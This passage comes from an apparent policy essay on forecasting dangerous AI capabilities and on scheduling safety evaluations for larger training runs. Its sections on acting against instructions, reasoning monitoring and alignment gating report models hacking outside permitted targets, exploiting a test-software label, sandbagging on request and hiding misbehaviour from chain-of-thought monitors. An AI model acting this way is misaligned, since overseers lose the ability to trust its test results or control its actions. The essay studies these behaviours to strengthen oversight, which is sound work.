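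Giving partial credit with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, didn't help much. The score was about as hard to predict as the correct answer's share, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A year earlier, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used the same score to turn a jump in performance into a gradual rise, so a score that rises gradually isn't necessarily one that a developer can forecast. To forecast results on a multiple-choice test, developers would do better to track the log-probability of the correct answers, even if they also report the ordinary score.

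### Fine-tuning a weaker model to look ahead

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on examples of the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher loss, meaning in a less capable model, and more examples raised that loss further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability.

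Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, fitting the curve to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checking it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict when an ability would appear up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on grade-school math, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead on the other two. All four leads fall short of a tenfold increase in compute. They contrast these results with the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

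They also counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues found, a difference of 0.1 at a loss of 2 corresponds to almost a threefold change in compute. Many of the errors were much smaller, but the margin is wide compared with a lead of two to four times.

A developer could still use the method by repeating it during training. In the 100-day run from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a forecast made with the old model and a 1.9x lead would cover training up to day 19. The developer would then have to fine-tune the partly trained model on days 19, 36 and 69 to extend the forecast to the end of the run. With a 4.3x lead, it would have to do so only on day 43.

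Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous task requires examples of that task and produces a model that is better at the task, which the developer then has to guard. The method may also be less suited to AI agents, which combine many skills. Snell and colleagues tested the method on a hard programming benchmark where Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the prediction because Meta had not trained a larger model on the same data.

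### Luck in training

A forecaster normally assumes that two models trained in the same way will have the same abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models hundreds of times and changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups: some models had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, and the others mostly failed.

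Zhao and colleagues found that the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one succeeded. Scoring didn't explain the split between successful and failed models, since it remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss.

They found something similar in language models. They took Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its upper layers with random values and resumed training, repeating this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the training data, some models learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time. The experiments used toy tasks and small, partly reset models, so the results can't show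 how much luck matters in a frontier run. If larger models generally learn more reliably, luck may distort the small-scale forecast more than the final result.

A developer can partly correct for this by repeating its small runs. If a small model has a 20 percent chance of learning a skill, ten runs have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one model that learns it. If each run costs a thousandth as much as the final one, all ten add only 1 percent to the cost.

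Another approach is to watch for signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that forecasts when an ability will appear in a particular training run, with a range for the date. It passed three blind tests. The main example was the formation of induction heads, parts of a network that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Researchers already knew what precedes the formation of induction heads, but they don't know the precursors of most of the abilities that worry them. Frontier developers also have only one run of each kind, with no comparison run in which the ability could not develop. A change in the training recipe can alter the timing too. The paper suggests building a library of runs in which developers deliberately block an ability, to measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm.

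### How often the fitted curves fail

The studies discussed so far explain particular failures, while Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how common failures are. They checked whether performance followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study. It did on 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

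Small changes in setup could also alter the pattern. On a commonsense quiz, scores improved smoothly for one research group's models but rose and fell for another's, even though both groups had trained on some of the same data. The groups used different architectures and different numbers of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could even change which of two training datasets looked better.

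The 39 percent doesn't measure how often forecasts of dangerous abilities would succeed, because most of the 46 tasks had nothing to do with danger and one of the two sets of models that Lourie and colleagues compared had no more than a billion parameters. They also acknowledge that better techniques might solve the problem. They advise checking that a task follows a predictable curve in the developer's own setup before relying on it. A company can do this by hiding its latest model's results and trying to forecast them from those of earlier models.

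Newer methods forecast better than loss alone. Patel's *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (2026) describes one that uses solutions written by experts or strong models. The candidate model reads a solution, and a program records how well the model predicts each token, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, such as rare words. The paper behind Patel's note, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), combines ten basic measures with eight weightings to get 80 candidate scores, calculated from the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

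Rankings of models on reasoning benchmarks based on these scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true results, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss. The scores also helped to forecast later performance from early results. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, which is more than the tenfold range a gate needs, the forecasts had about half the error of those based on loss or compute. But the method requires some early benchmark scores that are already informative, and the published example used HellaSwag, a commonsense test on which Du and colleagues saw steady improvement from the start. This example is not yet evidence that anyone can foresee an ability that today's models completely lack.

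The method is attractive for dangerous tasks because a developer could score models without asking them to produce anything harmful. Experts could write out the solution once, and the developer could keep it secure and score every new model against it. A model may assign a high probability to an expert's next step and still be unable to carry out the whole task on its own, so the developer would need to check the score against real attempts.

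### Forecasts for AI agents

Many of the abilities that a gate should catch are those of agents, which act over many steps using tools such as a command line. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They backtested each method, using only earlier data to forecast results that were already known. To do this, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group.

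Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first forecast a general measure of ability and predicted the score from that. This measure was either a rating based on users' preferences between pairs of answers or a single number summarizing results on several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error of each method in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
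|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through user-preference rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through benchmark summary | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from a model's release date. The date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs, while the compute figure covered only pretraining. This weakens the case for a gate based on compute alone, although the differences between methods are uncertain because there were so few leading models.

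An error of 8.2 points is large near a threshold. If a company would act at a score of 50 percent and forecasts 40, the true score has about a one in nine chance of exceeding 50, assuming errors follow a bell curve and are no larger than in the backtest. The errors would probably be larger, because some of the test periods lasted only two months, while a tenfold increase in training compute took well over a year at the pace up to 2024. The backtest also used question-answering and instruction-following benchmarks, which are easier to run than agent tasks.

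Pimpale and colleagues then forecast agent performance for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, they predicted 54 percent for a model with simple tools and 87 percent with the best available setup. The difference shows how much a forecast depends on the effort put into elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they predicted 55 and 66 percent, respectively. They warned that all these figures might be too low because their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

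The forecast dates had very wide ranges. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, the best guess was that agents would match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A company that prepared for the best-guess date could have been more than a year late, and the range was too wide to be useful to a company that wanted near-certainty before acting.

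### Predicting harm directly

Trials with human participants measure harm more directly than benchmarks do, but they can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating a new model's trial results from its benchmark scores, using the weighted sum U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ. Here U is the extra harm people can do with the model's help, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers derive from trials of earlier models. Researchers would run new trials as spot checks and whenever the estimate crossed a set limit.

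This could work for small updates, where the new model resembles the ones in the trials, but it is riskier after a tenfold increase in compute. A weighted sum assumes that ten more points on a benchmark always add the same amount of harm, and the ten-step example shows how wrong that assumption can be. There are also few trials for estimating the weights, so a formula with many benchmarks could fit past results closely and still predict poorly.

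Rare behavior is also hard to forecast, because a company might test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send millions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 toxic prompts to predict the risk of harmful outputs across much larger sets for eleven models. For every model, the forecast was too low at some set sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the worst underestimate was fivefold for the model with 1 billion parameters and 246-fold for the one with 27 billion. The study used one risk score and one collection of prompts, so the numbers may not apply to other behavior, but they suggest that a larger model isn't necessarily easier to predict.

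*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes related attempts to forecast power-seeking actions and assistance with dangerous chemistry. It also reports that abilities usually emerge at similar stages across training runs, but that some runs differ substantially. A developer therefore can't assume its next run will be typical.

### Using a forecast in a gate

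A forecast is most useful before training. If it suggests that a model may reach a dangerous level of hacking ability, the company can recruit suitable testers, prepare safeguards and decide which expensive trials to schedule. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated tests and training metrics could identify worrying models before a company pays for a full assessment.

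During training, the company can compare each new set of results with the forecast. If a half-trained model already does better than the forecast for the finished one, the company should bring the next full test forward. Without a forecast, it might not recognize the result as unusual.

A company that wrongly predicts a dangerous ability spends money on precautions it didn't need, but one that wrongly rules the ability out and skips the test may release a dangerous model. A gate should therefore treat the two errors differently. Given the record so far, forecasts are good enough to justify adding a test or running it earlier, but not skipping one after a tenfold increase. Between small updates, the company could reasonably rely on forecasts more, as long as the predicted result is further from the threshold than its forecasts' usual error.

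Like the tests themselves, these forecasts don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to measure. They can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can make models with similar training compute perform very differently. If a company changes its reinforcement learning after making a forecast, it needs a new forecast.

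A company can check how reliable its forecasts are by writing them down before each run, with a range for every test. If it gives 90 percent ranges for 20 tests, about two results should fall outside them. If six do, the ranges are probably too narrow, and the company should widen its safety buffer before the next run.

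## Choosing the tests for a tenfold increase

Forecasts can give a developer reason to add a test, but most developers start from the harms named in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set thresholds, called critical capability levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory set for models that could undermine human control.

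### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for how much a model can help people make weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can help a well-funded team develop a new one without recruiting from the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds make a similar distinction between helping novices and helping experts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

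Question sets are the cheapest tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on four sets for the High threshold. They focus on practical know-how and on fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong, which OpenAI thinks is one of the main obstacles for novices. Each question in the virology set describes an experiment and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Most of the expense comes at the start, because specialists have to write the questions and others have to take the test to provide a human baseline, as thirty-six virologists did for the virology set. Testing another model then takes little more than computing time.

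OpenAI's four tests for the Critical threshold are prediction tasks in biological design. The table shows the score that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Test | Warning score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 63% |
| High | Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 45% |
| High | Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 90% |
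| High | Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36% | 63% |
| Critical | How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Critical | How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | How a virus and its bacterial host will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

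The percentages count refusals as correct answers, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. This matters most on the hands-on knowledge test, where GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and refused most of the rest. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had not trained to refuse.

The High tests will reveal little about a model trained with ten times as much compute. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI may retire two of those because they are close to saturation, where models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. OpenAI already treats its leading models as High, and another pass would not change that.

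The Critical tests leave more room for scores to rise, and three of them are new and use unpublished laboratory data. OpenAI introduced these three while retiring two older tests. One asked the model to find which of five candidate molecules really bind to a target, without revealing that only one did. Some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". The other retired test graded DNA designs against a second AI model's predictions, so a model could score well by copying the second model's mistakes. OpenAI calls its warning levels for the new tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A score of 0.45 against a warning level of 0.75 is therefore only weak evidence of how far the model is from being dangerous.

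Trials with people come closer to testing the real danger. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on a difficult scenario with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The 15-day figure is an estimate, not a measurement of teams working without the model. The trial also took a lot of expert time, 512 hours before grading if every participant worked the full 16 hours.

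Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what result would have led to a different one. For a test to work as a gate, the company must specify that result before the trial starts. Otherwise, it can keep raising the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic described its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

Outside specialists can test models quickly if a company gives them access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no distinct step change in the model's biological ability. But with OpenAI's external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade screening for dangerous biological material.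 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

### Cyberattack

Cyber tests are a proxy for the risk of attacks on systems that many people depend on, such as power grids and banks. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills, but its current policy has no cyber threshold.

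Cyber tests have gone out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired the two it used for its High threshold, a set of hacking puzzles and the CVE-Bench benchmark, because models were scoring close to the maximum. One replacement, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, partly from memory. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw and used that instead.

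OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the original test, they scored 100 and 78.5 percent. Using new flaws made it harder for the models to rely on memory and left room to measure improvement in the next model. SRE-Bench, another recent addition, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of its challenges within four attempts, so the test has little room left to measure improvement.

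Even a fresh benchmark usually points the model to a known flaw, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in real systems. OpenAI therefore had its experts use GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. The model broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

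Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, got less alarming results. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company relying only on Irregular's tests could reasonably have placed the model below Critical, which is a reason to have more than one team attempt the hardest targets.

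Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a model ten times larger can't cross another cyber threshold. Further tests can still show whether the existing safeguards are strong enough for the larger model.

### Automating AI research

If AI systems took over most AI research, models could improve faster than people could test them, and every other danger on the list might arrive sooner. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for substantial acceleration and another for full automation of a research team. OpenAI's High threshold, as defined in 2025, is lower and applies to a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as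 an assistant.

OpenAI tests for this with tasks taken from research work. In one, a model has to find 41 real bugs that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra found 78 percent, which was below the warning score for High. In another, the model gets one advanced chip and five hours to improve a small open model through post-training. A single pass covers 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so it takes at most 60 chip-hours. These tests replaced an internal coding benchmark that models had nearly saturated and a set of research questions, some of which nobody could have solved under the test's conditions.

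The tests are cheap but cover only parts of the job. OpenAI notes that speeding up the training of a small language model doesn't show that a system could plan and run a frontier training run. No benchmark can directly measure Anthropic's second condition, because it concerns the pace of progress. The company has to track that pace and estimate how much of it comes from AI. People can dispute that judgment, as Mowshowitz does with Anthropic's November 2026 finding on Mythos 5.2.

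In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High in this category. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 75 days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the High threshold. A change like this, or like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump in coding, could easily fall between two tenfold increases.

Anthropic ruled out Claude Sonnet 5 as a risk in this category because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test, according to the system card (the safety document published with a model). This shortcut is sensible for a smaller, weaker model but can't be used for a larger one that beats every earlier model.

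### Acting against instructions

The tests so far measure what a model could do for someone who asked, but a model might also take harmful actions that nobody requested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI has no separate category for this, but its cyber safeguards must also cover attacks that a model starts on its own.

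After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible hacking task and a decoy target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replays are useful because they look like ordinary work, and once a company has recorded the tasks, it needs experts mainly to review the flags.

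Deciding whether to cross the threshold requires a broader judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably catch misbehavior. It lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The second limitation especially matters for a tenfold increase, because it weakens any argument based on the good behavior of smaller models. After disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

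### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts, but a model could misbehave without leaving any sign there. To test this, OpenAI has the model do a task and asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI then multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less.

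Another test measures whether a model can control its own chain of thought, for example by avoiding certain words while still solving the problem. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute found an increase from 48 to 93 percent on its own version of the test.

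The institute then measured how well GPT-6 Astra could do math without writing any reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve the problems that a model solves half the time. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. The institute had limited time and did not test whether the model could evade a monitor in practice.

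OpenAI did test that by instructing GPT-6 Astra to carry out forbidden side tasks in secret. The model often got past monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better, catching every attack on the decoy target and every attempt to hide a difficult math problem inside a coding task. The model therefore seems unable to conceal long reasoning that it needs, although it can conceal simpler misbehavior.

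None of the three companies has published a numerical threshold for monitorability. Google DeepMind's exploratory levels come closest, since they depend on whether a model has enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth to undermine human control. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new evidence of alignment, but did not specify the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz.

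### Whether to gate on alignment tests

The case for gating on behavior as well as ability is strongest for models that can already do serious harm. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, so any argument that it is safe has to rest on how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI already has a gate of this kind, which requires models of this class to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them.

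Ability tests also depend on the model doing its best. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This doesn't show that the model would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A company that doesn't know whether a model is underperforming can't be sure that a low score on a weapons test means low ability.

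However, a model that recognizes an alignment test may behave well only during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A developer may also train a model on situations that resemble the test. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to specify which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Alignment tests also have no obvious passing score. A company can compare a model's score on a virology exam with virologists' scores, but no human baseline shows how often an AI agent can acceptably exceed its permissions.

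These objections apply mostly to passing results. A model that attacks a decoy in a test has a real problem, whether or not it detected the test. The tests are therefore mature enough for a failure to stop a release, but a pass should count only as supporting evidence, alongside monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

### A tiered schedule

A developer can't afford to run all of these tests at every step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks training compute, general benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations as indicators of capability, in order of rising accuracy and cost. The schedule below follows the same logic. Cheap tests run at every release and every twofold increase in effective compute (the interval OpenAI chose in 2023), and slower tests run at each tenfold increase.

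| When | Test | Time and people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or 2x | Question sets; automated hacking and AI research tasks | Mostly computing time | Existing at releases; 2x trigger proposed |
| Release or 2x | Decoy targets, replayed work and monitoring tests | Computing time; staff to review flags | Existing at releases; 2x trigger proposed |
| Release or 2x | Comparison with the strongest fully tested model | Almost none | Existing at Anthropic; 2x trigger proposed |
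| 10x | Replacement of saturated tests with unpublished or recent material | Specialists to write and check it | Existing at OpenAI; 10x trigger proposed |
| 10x | Attacks on real, well-protected software | 12 to 41 hours per target, with expert supervision | Existing at OpenAI; 10x trigger proposed |
| 10x | Expert teams using the model | About 500 hours of expert time, plus grading | Existing at Anthropic; 10x trigger proposed |
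| 10x | Novices with and without the model | Up to several months | Occasional practice; routine use proposed |
| 10x | Outside specialists with a helpful-only version | About three weeks | Existing before some releases; 10x trigger proposed |
| 10x | Open-ended search for unlisted abilities | Two weeks and 20 to 30 specialists, as a starting point | Proposed |

Companies already rerun the tests that need few resources for small updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a minor release, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes the decoy test along with others for deception and resistance to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists three of the High question sets and all four Critical design tests again for a model specialized in the life sciences.

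A company should run the relevant expensive tests sooner than planned if a model makes a large gain on a cheap test or scores close to a threshold. The tenfold round runs even if the cheap tests show nothing unusual, in case they missed something. Its slow parts have to start early because a trial that takes months can't fit into the last three weeks before a release. The company could run the first sessions on a partly trained model, then retest the finished one.

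The company should also decide before testing which results will count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". A company that made this division in advance couldn't later reclassify an inconvenient result as informational.

The open-ended search is the least developed part of the schedule. The developer could give specialists from many fields versions of the new model and its predecessor that don't refuse requests, and ask them to find harmful or surprising things that only the new model can do. AI agents could search in parallel, and the developer would turn each serious discovery into a standard test for the next round. OpenAI built its decoy test only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a search like this might find such behavior before it causes an incident. Since nobody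 can show that a search for unknown abilities is complete, the gate would have to require a fixed amount of effort and a published account of what the searchers tried.

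## How far a test result can be trusted

If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test without cheating, it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A gate relies heavily on failures, because a company usually clears a model on the grounds that it did nothing dangerous enough in the tests.

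### Elicitation and compute-equivalent gain

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring its effect by compute-equivalent gain. This is the increase in training compute that would have improved a model's score as much as an added technique did.

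To calculate the gain from a technique, researchers measure the score that a model trained with compute C gets when using it. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need for the same score. The gain is C′/C. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP does as well with a web browser as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP does without one, the browser's gain is 8.

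Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers and could often calculate only a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
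|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | more than 13 on question answering | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
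| Software that runs the model as an agent (LATS) | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | more than 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) found that most of the post-training techniques it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A company could therefore test and release a model, and users could then add a technique that, on some tasks, improves it as much as the tenfold increase the gate was meant to control. Several of these gains would also have used up the 6x safety buffers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose in 2023 and 2024.

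The estimates are rough and apply to particular tasks. A model with a gain of 20 on math isn't as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* lists problems with the measure among its serious limitations. It calls for experiments on how well techniques combine, and for tests that bear directly on dangerous abilities. The figures are three years old. Current models routinely use tools and reason step by step, so testers now get some of these gains without extra work.

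The remaining gap can be large. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for software problems differed by 33 points between simple tools and the best available setup. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to reduce the gap by tuning its setup before each evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose the software that gives the model tools, try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix spurious failures before they run the main test.

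### More time and more attempts

A model may also fail because the testers stopped it too soon. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so it would have failed a test with a 24-hour limit.

Testers can check for this by plotting the success rate against the time or computation they allow. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If it has leveled off, more time or computation would probably not help much with the same setup. The largest budget should be at least what a serious attacker could use, which for a government could be far more than a testing team normally uses.

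Extra attempts help on some tasks and not others. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed third half the time on average, it would solve about 50 percent of all the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 67 percent with the best of many attempts. Raising the score further would require something else, such as better tools or further training.

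### Worst-case fine-tuning

In worst-case fine-tuning, testers train the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, or at a close substitute, and then test that version. They first remove its tendency to refuse. They can then train it on solutions written by experts, or use reinforcement learning if a program can check the answers. The test estimates how dangerous an attacker with similar skills and money could make the model.

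Even a little fine-tuning can change a test result. METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, reports an April 2026 experiment on whether models can control their written reasoning when told to. Researchers fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples, then tested them on a different kind of task. Average success rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent, so a developer who tested only the original models would have underestimated this ability by a factor of three.

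This remedy matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. The developer can't withdraw such a model if someone later finds a better method. For other models, the main concerns are theft and customers misusing a fine-tuning service. Many attackers could afford the compute, since 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $700,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

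The fine-tuned model is itself dangerous, so the developer has to guard it. Its score also depends on the training data. If the testers use data that no attacker could obtain, they may teach the model something it would never have learned from an attacker. A developer should therefore use data that a capable attacker could plausibly collect, and record how much effort its own team put in.

### How much a clean record leaves open

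Even a well-elicited model may fail every trial by chance. If it succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate consistent with n straight failures at 95 percent confidence. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A model that fails all 100 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. If people then make 10,000 real attempts, as many as 300 could succeed. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would fail all 100 trials about 90 percent of the time, and 10,000 real attempts would still produce about ten successes. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials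 without a success.

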